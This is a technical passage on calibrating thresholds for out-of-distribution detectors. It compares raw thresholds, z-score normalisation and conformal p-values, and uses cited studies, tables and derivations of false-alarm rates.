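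The number of test inputs limits how precisely the test can measure a rate. A measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 ID inputs and about 0.7 with 1,000.

The number of detectors or domains matters separately. Thai and Nguyen (2026) show this for industrial inspection in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* Their detector measures how far image features lie from the main directions of variation in a few normal images of a product. They asked how many product categories a test needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate for a new category.

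Suppose a threshold causes no false alarms in most categories but flags everything in a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The average false-alarm rate is then $\alpha$, but the probability of seeing no false alarms in $n$ randomly chosen categories is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Getting this probability below 5% requires at least 14 categories for $\alpha = 0.20$, 29 for $0.10$ and 59 for $0.05$. A test that makes no assumptions about how categories differ needs at least this many, even if it finds no false alarms.

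More images of the same categories don't help. Thai and Nguyen had only three or four categories left for this final check, and none of their 960 configurations could certify a usable threshold for a new category. Most published transfer tests, including those below, cover fewer than 14 detectors or domains, so they can show that a threshold fails but can't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

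### Misplaced thresholds and lost rankings

A high error rate in a new domain can come from a misplaced threshold or from scores that separate the classes poorly. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested classifiers that detect AI-written text on writing from an unfamiliar domain. One classifier's scores had shifted as a group, and a new threshold could correct much of the error. Another had an AUROC of only 0.806 in the new domain, so the paper attributes its many false alarms to poor separation of human and AI text.

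Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, found a much larger loss with distance scores. Using four surveillance video datasets and four pretrained image models, Rashidi built a reference set from the normal frames of one dataset and scored the test frames of all four by their distance to the five nearest reference frames. The average AUROC was 0.704 within the same dataset and 0.499 across datasets, no better than chance. With a Mahalanobis score on three of the datasets, AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.497.

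Changing the threshold cannot fix an AUROC of 0.5. The detector was comparing one camera's footage with another camera's background, so even normal frames were far from the reference data. In the worst pairing, the AUROC fell to 0.340, so normal frames usually scored higher than anomalous ones. Using reference frames from the new camera would bring the detector back to the same-dataset case. This failure differs from the problem of sharing a threshold between detectors that each have suitable reference data. Those detectors still rank frames properly, but their scores are on different scales.

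### A threshold that fails in its own domain

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, found that distance thresholds can fail even when the model and domain stay the same. They trained classifiers to recognise what a user is asking for and to detect requests outside the known categories. The standard procedure used the same validation set to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. A second procedure left a third of the ID validation examples out of the tuning and used them to choose the threshold. Both procedures also used OOD validation examples where a dataset had them.

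With the Mahalanobis score, the results on the test sets were as follows. Accuracy covers both recognising known requests and detecting unknown ones.

| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy, reused validation data | Accuracy, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| ROSTD | 99.6% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| BANK77OOS | 94.2% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| OOSBANK | 96.6% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| OOSCREDIT | 97.2% | 85.6% | 93.7% |
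| BANK, 75% of categories known | 90.6% | 44.3% | 83.7% |
| StackOverflow, 75% of categories known | 91.9% | 71.8% | 84.9% |

The AUROCs are from the standard procedure. The second procedure changed them by at most 0.3 percentage points, so almost all the improvement came from a better threshold. Accuracy changed much less for two scores based on the classifier's outputs instead of distances, by at most 2.3 points.

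Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the validation examples. On CLINC, no validation example from a known category seemed to have a Mahalanobis score above 3,000, while many test examples did. A threshold fitted to such low scores flags many ordinary requests.

A score based on cosine similarity did even worse. On BANK77OOS, its accuracy was 52.5% with reused data and 83.1% with held-out data. The score compares each input with the examples in the validation set, so under the standard procedure a validation input could presumably match itself. That would explain why its AUROC was perfect on the validation data of all seven datasets.

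### Evidence from confidence scores

The clearest comparison of thresholds across models uses classifier probabilities, not distances. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied an assistant that follows a conversation and can offer a short hint at each pause. A model called the gate estimates the probability that a hint is needed, and the assistant offers one if this exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a hint at a pause that didn't need one. They tested six gates on the same 28,058 pauses and found the threshold that gave each one a certain false-alarm rate:

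| Gate model | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.545 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.565 | 0.370 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.115 | 0.060 |

At a 2% false-alarm rate, the thresholds range from 0.205 to 0.725, a factor of 3.5. The table also allows a rough frozen-threshold test. Gemma-3-1B's 2% threshold of 0.355 would give SmolLM2 a false-alarm rate of just over 10%, because SmolLM2 reaches 10% at 0.370. SmolLM2's 2% threshold of 0.725 would give Gemma-3-1B a rate below 1%, but the assistant would miss many useful hints.

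A model's overall performance does not show whether its threshold will transfer. F1 combines the share of offered hints that were needed with the share of needed hints that were offered. With thresholds chosen for each model, SmolLM2 had an F1 of 78.0% and Gemma-3-1B had 76.0%. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 points of F1 when it used another model's threshold. These gates all learned the same task and produce numbers between 0 and 1. Distances from different detectors usually share neither a training task nor a range, so there is less reason to expect their thresholds to agree.

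Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, tested whether calibration could give one threshold a similar meaning on several datasets. The system answers questions from retrieved documents and stops searching when its estimated probability of answering correctly passes a threshold. This too is a confidence score, not a distance. The raw score's medians on six question sets had a spread of 0.352. When Pu fitted a logistic formula on 300 questions from one set and applied it unchanged to all six, the spread fell to 0.048.

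Part of that reduction may come from a narrower range of scores. The formula combines seven measurements, each between 0 and 1, but with the published weights its output can only lie between about 0.41 and 0.79. If the raw score could take any value from 0 to 1, the spread fell from about a third of the available range to about an eighth, which is still a substantial improvement. But similar medians don't guarantee similar error rates, because those depend on how many scores lie beyond the threshold.

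The calibration also didn't transfer to a different kind of source. When Pu applied the same formula to web snippets instead of Wikipedia passages, the average AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651, so the ranking itself was worse.

### When one threshold is enough

A fixed threshold sometimes works for several models without calibration. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, designed a router that selects how a language model processes retrieved documents. The router measures the model's accuracy on a task when the model reads all the documents together. If accuracy is below 30%, the router has the model answer from each document separately. Otherwise it uses one of several methods that score the documents. The threshold came from a single model, and the router applied it unchanged to four others.

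The 30% threshold worked on the two main tasks because no accuracy was close to it. Every combination of model and task that the router assigned to separate reading had an accuracy of 18.1% or less, and every other combination had at least 59.9%. Any threshold between those values would have produced the same decisions. Accuracy also has a common unit, since 30% means the same proportion of correct answers for every model. It describes a model's performance on a whole task, whereas a distance score describes a single input.

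The gap didn't persist in other conditions. On a third task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 29.8%, just below the threshold. A better retrieval method raised it to 34.6%, so the router would have stopped using separate reading, even though separate reading still improved accuracy by 20.8 points.

The same reasoning gives a general condition for distance scores. Let $q_j^{\text{ID}}(1-\alpha)$ be the score that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of detector $j$'s ID inputs stay below, and let $q_j^{\text{OOD}}(\beta)$ be the score that only a fraction $\beta$ of its OOD inputs stay below. For continuous scores, a single threshold $t$ keeps every detector's false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ and its miss rate at or below $\beta$ if

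$$\max_j\, q_j^{\text{ID}}(1-\alpha) \;\le\; t \;\le\; \min_j\, q_j^{\text{OOD}}(\beta).$$

A single threshold can separate ID from OOD inputs in every detector only if the highest ID score from any detector is below the lowest OOD score from any detector. In the example with A and B, ID scores reach 160 in B and OOD scores start at 15 in A, so no single threshold works for both.

The left side can be estimated from held-out ID data, but the right side depends on OOD inputs that haven't arrived yet. The gap between them can be wide for images from a foreign domain and vanish for unseen classes from a familiar one. Even where the gap exists, the condition only sets an upper limit on false alarms, so the actual rates can still differ between detectors. Keeping the rates equal requires setting the threshold at the same quantile of each detector's ID scores, with either separate thresholds or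 a common scale for the scores.

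## Rescaling scores by their mean and spread

A z-score tells how many standard deviations a score lies above the detector's usual ID score. To calibrate detector $j$, an engineer runs it on held-out ID examples, computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their scores, and stores both numbers with the detector. Every later score becomes

$$z_j(x) = \frac{s_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

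The input that scored 14 in detector A and 130 in detector B has a z-score of $(14-10)/1 = 4$ in A and $(130-100)/30 = 1$ in B. Choosing the lowest z-score therefore selects B's adapter, whereas choosing the lowest raw score selected A's. Almost none of A's own inputs score as high as 14, while about one in six of B's own inputs score above 130 if B's scores follow a normal distribution.

A z-score of 1 means only that the input's distance is not unusual for B. A detector with poor features can give the same z-score to an input from an unrelated task.

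### One cut-off, many thresholds

Because $\sigma_j$ is positive, flagging inputs with a z-score above $c$ is the same as giving each detector its own raw threshold:

$$z_j(x) > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_j(x) > \mu_j + c\,\sigma_j.$$

With $c = 2$, the raw thresholds are 12 for A and 160 for B. A system that stored those two numbers would flag the same inputs without computing z-scores. For a detector used alone, z-scoring is only a convenient way to choose the threshold.

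Rescaling does help when a system compares scores. If an input has a z-score of 0.5 in A and 1 in B, both detectors accept it at $c = 2$, and the router can't tell from thresholds alone which adapter fits better. Rescaling also helps when a system adds scores. If A's and B's ID scores vary independently, B contributes 900 of the 901 units of variance in their raw sum, so A has almost no influence on the result.

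Z-scores also let one setting control many detectors. An operator with fifty adapters can move all fifty thresholds at once by changing $c$ from 2 to 3. Adding a new adapter requires only the mean and standard deviation of its scores.

### Origins in speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Its score is the log of the ratio between the recording's likelihood under a model of that person and its likelihood under a general model of all speakers. The system accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold, which is usually the same for everyone. Unlike a high distance, a high score means a good match.

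*A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques* (Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2005) describes two standard corrections, which it credits to *Score Normalization for Text-Independent Speaker Verification Systems* (Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas, 2000). Z-norm runs each speaker's model on recordings of other people, called impostors, and standardises the model's scores by the mean and standard deviation of the impostor scores. T-norm instead scores each new recording against a set of impostors' models and standardises the recording's score by the mean and standard deviation of those scores.

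Both corrections standardise by impostor scores, aiming to keep the share of accepted impostors steady from one speaker to the next. Speaker verification can do this because recordings of other people are a reasonable sample of future impostors. An OOD detector has no such sample of future OOD inputs, so z-scoring uses ID scores instead and aims to keep the false-alarm rate steady.

Z-norm is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each speaker, as shown above. T-norm isn't, because its mean and standard deviation change with every recording. Suppose two recordings both score 3 against the claimed speaker's model. If the first recording's scores against impostor models average 0 and the second's average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, their T-norm scores are 3 and 1. T-norm can therefore reorder inputs within one detector and change its AUROC, which z-scoring cannot do. An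 adapter router could use the same idea by comparing an input's score in one detector with its scores in all the others, but the detectors would first have to be on a common scale.

Mariéthoz and Bengio derived both corrections from a single decision rule, but they had to assume that genuine and impostor scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. On 27,893 trials from a US government evaluation, their version performed the same as the originals. They saw no reason why the scores should be normal and suggested fitting more flexible distributions. Navratil and Ramaswamy argue in *The awe and mystery of t-norm* (2003) that, under certain local assumptions, T-norm itself makes both groups of scores normal. A fixed shift and scale couldn't do this, because they don't change a distribution's shape.

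*A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition* (2017) gives a theoretical reason why such corrections help. A system needs no normalisation under ideal conditions, which the paper calls fragile, but it does when conditions change between training and use. Similarly, Mahalanobis detectors with equal dimensions would need no rescaling if the Gaussian model held exactly.

### Rescaling outlier scores

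Outlier detection, the search for unusual records in an unlabelled dataset, has the same problem. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, noted that a score that marks an outlier in one dataset can be ordinary in another, even with the same method. Their Gaussian scaling turns a z-score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \max\big(0,\; 2\Phi(z) - 1\big),$$

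where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The input from the A/B example gets 0.99994 in A and 0.68 in B. Kriegel and colleagues read $p$ as a rough probability that a record is an outlier, although the formula takes no account of how common outliers are.

Every score at or below the mean becomes 0. This does little harm in outlier detection, where nobody needs to rank the ordinary records. But a router would lose information, because an input that scores slightly below average in three detectors would get 0 in all three.

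Kriegel and colleagues measured the benefit with an error that averages the mean $p$ of ordinary records and the mean $1-p$ of outliers. For nearest-neighbour distances on a set of handwritten digits, the error was 30.9% when they stretched the scores linearly to the range from 0 to 1, and 12.0% with Gaussian scaling. Replacing scores with ranks gave 26.7%, little better than linear stretching. But ranks spread the ordinary records evenly between 0 and 1, which alone produces an error of about 25%, so this result is not evidence against using ranks to set thresholds.

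They also averaged the scores of several detectors, where rescaling can change the ranking. With four different methods combined, the AUROCs were:

| Scores averaged | Network intrusions | Object images |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| Standardised by mean and standard deviation | 93.9% | 80.5% |
| Kriegel and colleagues' scaling | 94.1% | 80.0% |

When all the detectors used the local outlier factor with different neighbourhood sizes, the AUROC on the object images was about 79% with or without rescaling. This method gives ordinary records a score of about 1 whatever the neighbourhood size, so the detectors' scores were probably already close to a common scale.

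These means and standard deviations came from the unlabelled data, which included outliers. An OOD system that calibrates on held-out ID examples avoids most of that contamination.

### When the shapes differ

The false-alarm rate at a given $c$ still depends on the shape of the score distribution. For ideal Mahalanobis scores, which follow a chi-square distribution, the rates are:

| Distribution of ID scores | $z > 1.645$ | $z > 3$ | $z > 4$ |
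|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Chi-square, 768 dimensions | 5.3% | 0.20% | 0.008% |
| Chi-square, 64 dimensions | 5.9% | 0.41% | 0.04% |
| Chi-square, 4 dimensions | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

At a cut-off meant for 5% false alarms, the shape of the score distribution makes little difference. At $z > 3$, the four-dimensional detector raises about ten times as many false alarms as it would if its scores were normally distributed, and at $z > 4$ more than a hundred times as many. Z-scoring is therefore adequate for moderate false-alarm rates in high dimensions, but not for rare alarms from detectors that keep only a few directions.

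Standardising a distance also gives a different result from standardising its square. In four dimensions, a z-score threshold of 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4% for the squared Mahalanobis distance, 0.39% for the distance itself, and 0.13% for the cube root of the squared distance, which is the same as for a normal distribution. All three versions rank inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC, which therefore can't be used to choose between them. Detectors that share a cut-off should all use the same transformation, preferably one that makes the ID scores roughly symmetric.

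Another remedy keeps the scores as they are and replaces the normal distribution. Kriegel and colleagues observed that nearest-neighbour scores in low dimensions look more like a Gamma distribution, a skewed family that includes the chi-square. Matching a Gamma distribution to a detector requires only the stored mean and standard deviation:

$$\text{shape} = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{scale} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

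The four-dimensional detector has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so both gamma parameters equal 2. This gamma distribution is the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, so it gives the correct rate of 1.4% at $z = 3$. Real scores rarely fit this well. In Kriegel and colleagues' experiments, no single distribution was always best, though Gaussian scaling was usually a good choice.

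If we know only the mean and standard deviation of the ID scores and assume nothing about the distribution's shape, the share of scores at or above $z = c$ can be as high as $1/(1+c^2)$, by Cantelli's inequality. For $c = 3$, that is 10%. Guaranteeing at most 5% would require $c = 4.36$, which would raise B's threshold from 149, the value for a normal distribution, to 231. B would then miss many more OOD inputs.

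### Other centres and units

Variants of the z-score subtract a different centre or divide by a different unit. They don't all choose the same adapter for the A/B input:

| Rescaling | Result in A | Result in B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 130 | A |
| Subtract the mean | 4 | 30 | A |
| Divide by the mean | 1.4 | 1.3 | B |
| z-score | 4 | 1 | B |
| Distance from the 95% point, in standard deviations | 2.36 | −0.64 | B |

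(The last row assumes normal scores in both detectors.)

A median-based version protects against stray examples in the calibration set. Suppose an engineer calibrates B on 100 examples and one of them is a mislabelled OOD input that scores 1,000. The mean rises from 100 to 109 and the standard deviation from 30 to about 94, so the threshold at $c = 3$ jumps from 190 to about 392. The median hardly moves. Neither does the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median. For normal data, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the robust score is

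$$z_{\text{rob}} = \frac{s - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The MAD is insensitive to the tails, which is a drawback when ID scores are skewed. For a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, a threshold of 3 on the robust score gives about 3.1% false alarms, more than twice the rate for the same threshold on the ordinary z-score. Median-based scaling therefore suits a contaminated calibration set better than a clean but skewed one.

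De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, centre each score on an ID quantile instead. Their system, Voyager, detects OOD images with the image-text model CLIP. It has 1,981 "experts", each of which averages CLIP's confidence over a different subset of the model's 12 layers. Oriented so that higher means more OOD, the normalised score is

$$D_i(x) = \frac{s_i(x) - q_i(0.95)}{\sigma_i},$$

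where $q_i(0.95)$ is the score that 95% of ID images stay below. At $D_i = 0$, every expert has a 5% false-alarm rate on the calibration images, whatever the shape of its scores. Away from zero, the rates again depend on shape.

Voyager uses $D_i$ only to train its router. The best experts for an ID training image are those that place it furthest inside the boundary, while the best for an image from a separate web set, which stands in for OOD data, are those that place it furthest outside. The router learns from these examples to choose an expert based on the image's features. At test time, the system uses the chosen expert's raw score, averaged over five independently trained routers.

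This is a little surprising, because De la Jara and colleagues introduced the normalisation on the grounds that raw expert scores "are not directly comparable", and the same threshold applies to images sent to different experts. Detection still improved, with an average FPR@95 of 18.86% when ImageNet was the ID data, compared with 30.70% for a fixed combination of layers. They also tried simple rules for selecting an expert without a trained router. One rule chose the expert whose score lay furthest from its own ID boundary. The best rule chose the expert with the highest raw confidence and had an FPR@95 of 28.93%. The learned choice of layers seems to account for most of the gain, and none of these results shows how much normalising the test scores would add.

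The simplest variant only shifts the scores. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, use it to combine nine small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of malicious prompts. These classifiers produce probabilities, not distances. For each classifier $j$, they find the threshold $\tau_j$ with the best F1 on held-out data and move it to 0.5:

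$$p'_j(x) = p_j(x) - \tau_j + 0.5.$$

The system averages $p'_j$ over a few of the classifiers and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows that this happens exactly when those classifiers' average raw probability exceeds their average threshold.

Shifting the scores aligns the thresholds, but some classifiers can still affect the combined decision more than others. If a classifier's threshold is 0.9, its shifted score ranges from −0.9 to 0.1, so it can count heavily towards accepting a prompt but only slightly towards flagging one. Dividing by each classifier's spread would change its influence relative to the others. Distances need this division more than probabilities do, because their spreads can differ by a factor of 30, as in A and B, while probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

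### Estimating the mean and spread from 100 examples

Every calibration set gives a slightly different mean and standard deviation. With $n$ normally distributed ID scores, the standard errors are approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\sigma) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\mu + c\,\hat\sigma) \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{c^2}{2n}}.$$

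For $n = 100$, the mean is off by about 0.1 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by about 7%. The effect on the false-alarm rate is larger than these figures suggest:

| Cut-off | Intended rate | Standard error of the threshold | Range of actual rates (two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1.645$ | 5% | 0.15σ | 2.6% to 9.0% |
| $c = 3$ | 0.13% | 0.23σ | 0.03% to 0.57% |

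Two detectors with thresholds set for 5% could thus easily end up at 3% and 8%, even if their scores are normally distributed. Skewed scores make the standard deviation harder to estimate. For chi-square scores with four degrees of freedom, its standard error is about 11%, compared with 7% for normal scores.

Using the 95% quantile, as Voyager does, avoids assuming a shape for the score distribution but increases the noise. With 100 normally distributed scores, the quantile's standard error is about 0.21σ, compared with 0.15σ for the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. De la Jara and colleagues had 4,000 ID images for ImageNet, which reduces the quantile's error to about 0.03σ.

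### One threshold for several image domains

Li and colleagues use z-scores for precisely this purpose in their system UFCOD. Its image model is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and the training data consisted of celebrity faces. UFCOD adds noise to an image at ten levels and records two numbers: the total squared size of the model's noise predictions, and how much these predictions change from one level to the next. With $f$ for this pair of numbers and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ for the 80 to 150 reference examples from a domain, the score is a smoothed nearest-neighbour distance:

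$$s(f) = -T\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f-f_i\rVert}{T}\right), \qquad T = 0.5.$$

UFCOD then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed on the reference examples. Li and colleagues don't state whether they leave out each example's distance to itself. If they keep it, that distance of 0 adds 1 to each reference example's sum, and a new input's sum has no such term.

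Including the self-distance matters most for isolated examples. A reference example whose only near neighbour lies at distance 1 scores 1.0 without it and −0.06 with it, while the score of an example with ten neighbours at distance 0.1 moves only from −1.05 to −1.11. Including it therefore lowers the mean and compresses the upper tail, so ordinary new inputs get z-scores that are too high. Leaving each example out of the sum when scoring it prevents this, as does using a separate calibration set.

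The choice of reference examples may also introduce bias. Li and colleagues choose examples that cover the ID data well instead of sampling them at random, so the mean and spread of these examples' scores may differ from those of typical ID inputs.

As evidence for the calibration, the paper gives the ID scores of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs of SVHN:

| | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 SD | SVHN mean | SVHN SD |
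|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −2.17 | 0.78 | −2.45 | 0.84 |
| z-scores | 0.08 | 0.86 | −0.12 | 1.06 |

These scores must come from ID images outside the reference set, because the z-scores of the reference examples would have a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. The two means differ from 0 by about as much as sampling error would produce with 100 to 150 examples, and they show no sign of a large self-distance bias.

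The table also shows that the two datasets were on nearly the same scale before z-scoring. Z-scoring reduced the difference between their means from about a third of a standard deviation to about a fifth, but it increased the gap between their standard deviations from 8% to 23%. The comparison omits CelebA, the third ID dataset in the experiments.

Even the direction of these scores is uncertain. The formula gives higher scores to OOD inputs, but the documentation of the code, *UFCOD*, describes higher scores as more likely ID. Li and colleagues use ten neighbours, so the sum has ten terms and the formula can't give a score below −1.15. Both raw means are well below that, so the table's values probably follow the code's convention.

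Li and colleagues report only AUROC, not error rates at a shared threshold, but those rates can be roughly estimated by assuming the scores are normally distributed. In the code's direction, a raw threshold that flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images would flag about 12% of SVHN images. After z-scoring, a threshold meant to flag 5% would flag about 2% of CIFAR-10 images and 7.5% of SVHN images. In the formula's direction, the raw rates would be 5% for CIFAR-10 and 3% for SVHN, and z-scoring would change them to 3.4% and 4.8%. Either way, z-scoring narrows the gap only slightly. A convincing test would need domains whose raw scores differ as much as A's and B's do, with false-alarm and detection rates measured at one fixed value of $c$.

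## Converting scores to p-values with a bounded false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate at a given z-score depends on the shape of the detector's score distribution. Ranks remove this dependence. The engineer counts how many held-out ID inputs scored at least as high as the new input, instead of measuring how far its score lies above the mean.

### The conformal p-value

Let $F_j(t)$ be the share of detector $j$'s ID scores at or below $t$. If the engineer knew $F_j$ and the scores were continuous, $1-F_j(s_j(x))$ would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID inputs, so 5% of them would get a value below 0.05. In practice the engineer has only $n$ calibration scores, and replaces $F_j$ with the empirical distribution function $\hat F_j(t)$, the share of those scores at or below $t$.

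Using $1-\hat F_j$ as the p-value flags too many inputs. With 20 calibration scores and a 5% target, this rule flags a new input even when one calibration score is higher. A new ID input ranks among the top two of 21 scores with probability 2/21, so the false-alarm rate would be 9.5%. Every score above the calibration maximum would get a p-value of 0, as if no ID input could score that high.

The conformal p-value corrects both errors by counting the new score as a member of the group:

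$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_j(x_i) \ge s_j(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few ID inputs score as high as the new input. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this p-value in detail. In that paper a low score marks an outlier, so the formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new one.

Suppose detector A has these 19 calibration scores:

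8.1, 8.5, 8.8, 9.0, 9.2, 9.4, 9.5, 9.7, 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3, 10.4, 10.6, 10.8, 11.0, 11.3, 11.6, 12.2

| New score in A | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 10 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| 11.2 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 11.8 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 14 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

Flagging inputs with $p \le 0.05$ means flagging those that score above 12.2. The input that scored 14 in A scored 130 in B. If 3 of B's 19 calibration scores are 130 or higher, its p-value there is 0.20, the same as for a score of 11.2 in A.

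### Why the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the target

The proof relies only on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and a new ID input doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but this assumption may fail if the data drift after deployment.

The new score and the $n$ calibration scores form a pool of $n+1$ scores. Let $k$ be the largest whole number not above $\alpha(n+1)$. A pooled score is extreme if at most $k$ scores in the pool, including itself, are at least as high. The new input has $p \le \alpha$ exactly when its score is extreme.

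At most $k$ scores in the pool can be extreme. All the extreme scores are at least as high as the lowest extreme one, and by definition only $k$ scores can be. Under exchangeability, a new ID input is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places in the pool, so

$$P(p \le \alpha \mid \text{ID}) \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The argument holds for any model, score and score distribution, even with ties. Without ties, the first inequality becomes an equality. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, use this equality to show that the false-alarm rate is almost exactly the target. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the rate is 4.95% with 100 calibration examples but only 3.2% with 30, because 5% of 31 is 1.55, which is rounded down to 1.

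The detector must treat the calibration examples and the new input alike. Calibrating on the training examples breaks this condition. In the earlier Gaussian calculation with 768 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, nearly every new ID input would then get the smallest possible p-value.

Some violations are less obvious. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) warns that conformal p-values are invalid for some methods in the outlier-detection library PyOD, including COPOD and ECOD, because these methods do not apply a fixed scoring function after training. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) trains image classifiers on synthetic outliers whose distance from the ID data depends on Mahalanobis scores from a calibration set. Because that set influences training, the p-values are computed from a second calibration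 set.

### Why ranks also correct for shape

Like AUROC, a conformal p-value depends only on the order of the scores. Shifting or rescaling the distances therefore leaves every p-value unchanged, as does replacing them with their squares, their logarithms or any other strictly increasing function. Nonlinear functions such as the square and the logarithm generally do change z-scores.

When scores are continuous, the p-value of an in-distribution input is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. This distribution depends only on $n$. If a 64-dimensional Mahalanobis detector, a 768-dimensional one, and an autoencoder are each calibrated on the same number of examples, a single p-value cut-off therefore gives them all the same false-alarm rate, on average over calibration sets.

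As with z-scores, a single p-value cut-off corresponds to a different raw threshold for each detector. With 100 calibration examples, $p \le 0.05$ means that the input's score is above the fifth-highest calibration score, or above the fiftieth-highest with 1,000 examples.

### The rate that one calibration set delivers

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but a deployed detector uses just one. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low for every future input.

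Bates and colleagues describe this variation with a result from earlier work on conformal prediction. For continuous scores and independent calibration examples, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{realised rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of realised rates |
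|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

If a library has fifty adapters with 100 calibration examples each, four or five of them will probably have a false-alarm rate above 8%. If the scores really were normal, the false-alarm rate would vary a little less with z-scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.1. The rate varies more with p-values because they don't assume a distribution for the scores.

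With $n$ calibration examples and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the relative spread of the realised rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Its precision therefore depends on the number of calibration scores beyond the threshold, which is about $n\alpha$. With 1,000 examples and a 5% target, that number is about 50. A 0.1% target needs about 50,000 examples for the same relative precision.

An engineer who needs assurance about one particular calibration set can choose a stricter threshold. By the Beta formula, to be 90% sure that the realised rate is at most 5%, the engineer must set the threshold at the second-highest of 100 calibration scores, or at the 41st-highest of 1,000. The average rates are about 2% and 4.1%, respectively.

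Bates and colleagues extend this assurance to every cut-off at once. They replace the $i$-th smallest possible p-value, $i/(n+1)$, with a larger number $b_i$. If $U_{(1)} \le \dots \le U_{(n)}$ are $n$ random numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted, the $b_i$ must satisfy

$$P\big(U_{(1)} \le b_1, \dots, U_{(n)} \le b_n\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the adjusted p-values keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every target $\alpha$. With $n = 1{,}000$ calibration examples and $\delta = 0.1$, an adjustment based on Simes' inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A simpler bound adds about 0.039 to every p-value, so none could fall below a 1% cut-off.

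### The smallest possible p-value

With $n$ calibration examples, no conformal p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. A detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples to flag anything at $\alpha = 0.05$, 99 at 0.01 and 999 at 0.001. With fewer, it meets the target false-alarm rate only because it never raises an alarm. P-values also discard information about how extreme a score is. In detector A, scores of 14 and 1,400 both get a p-value of 0.05.

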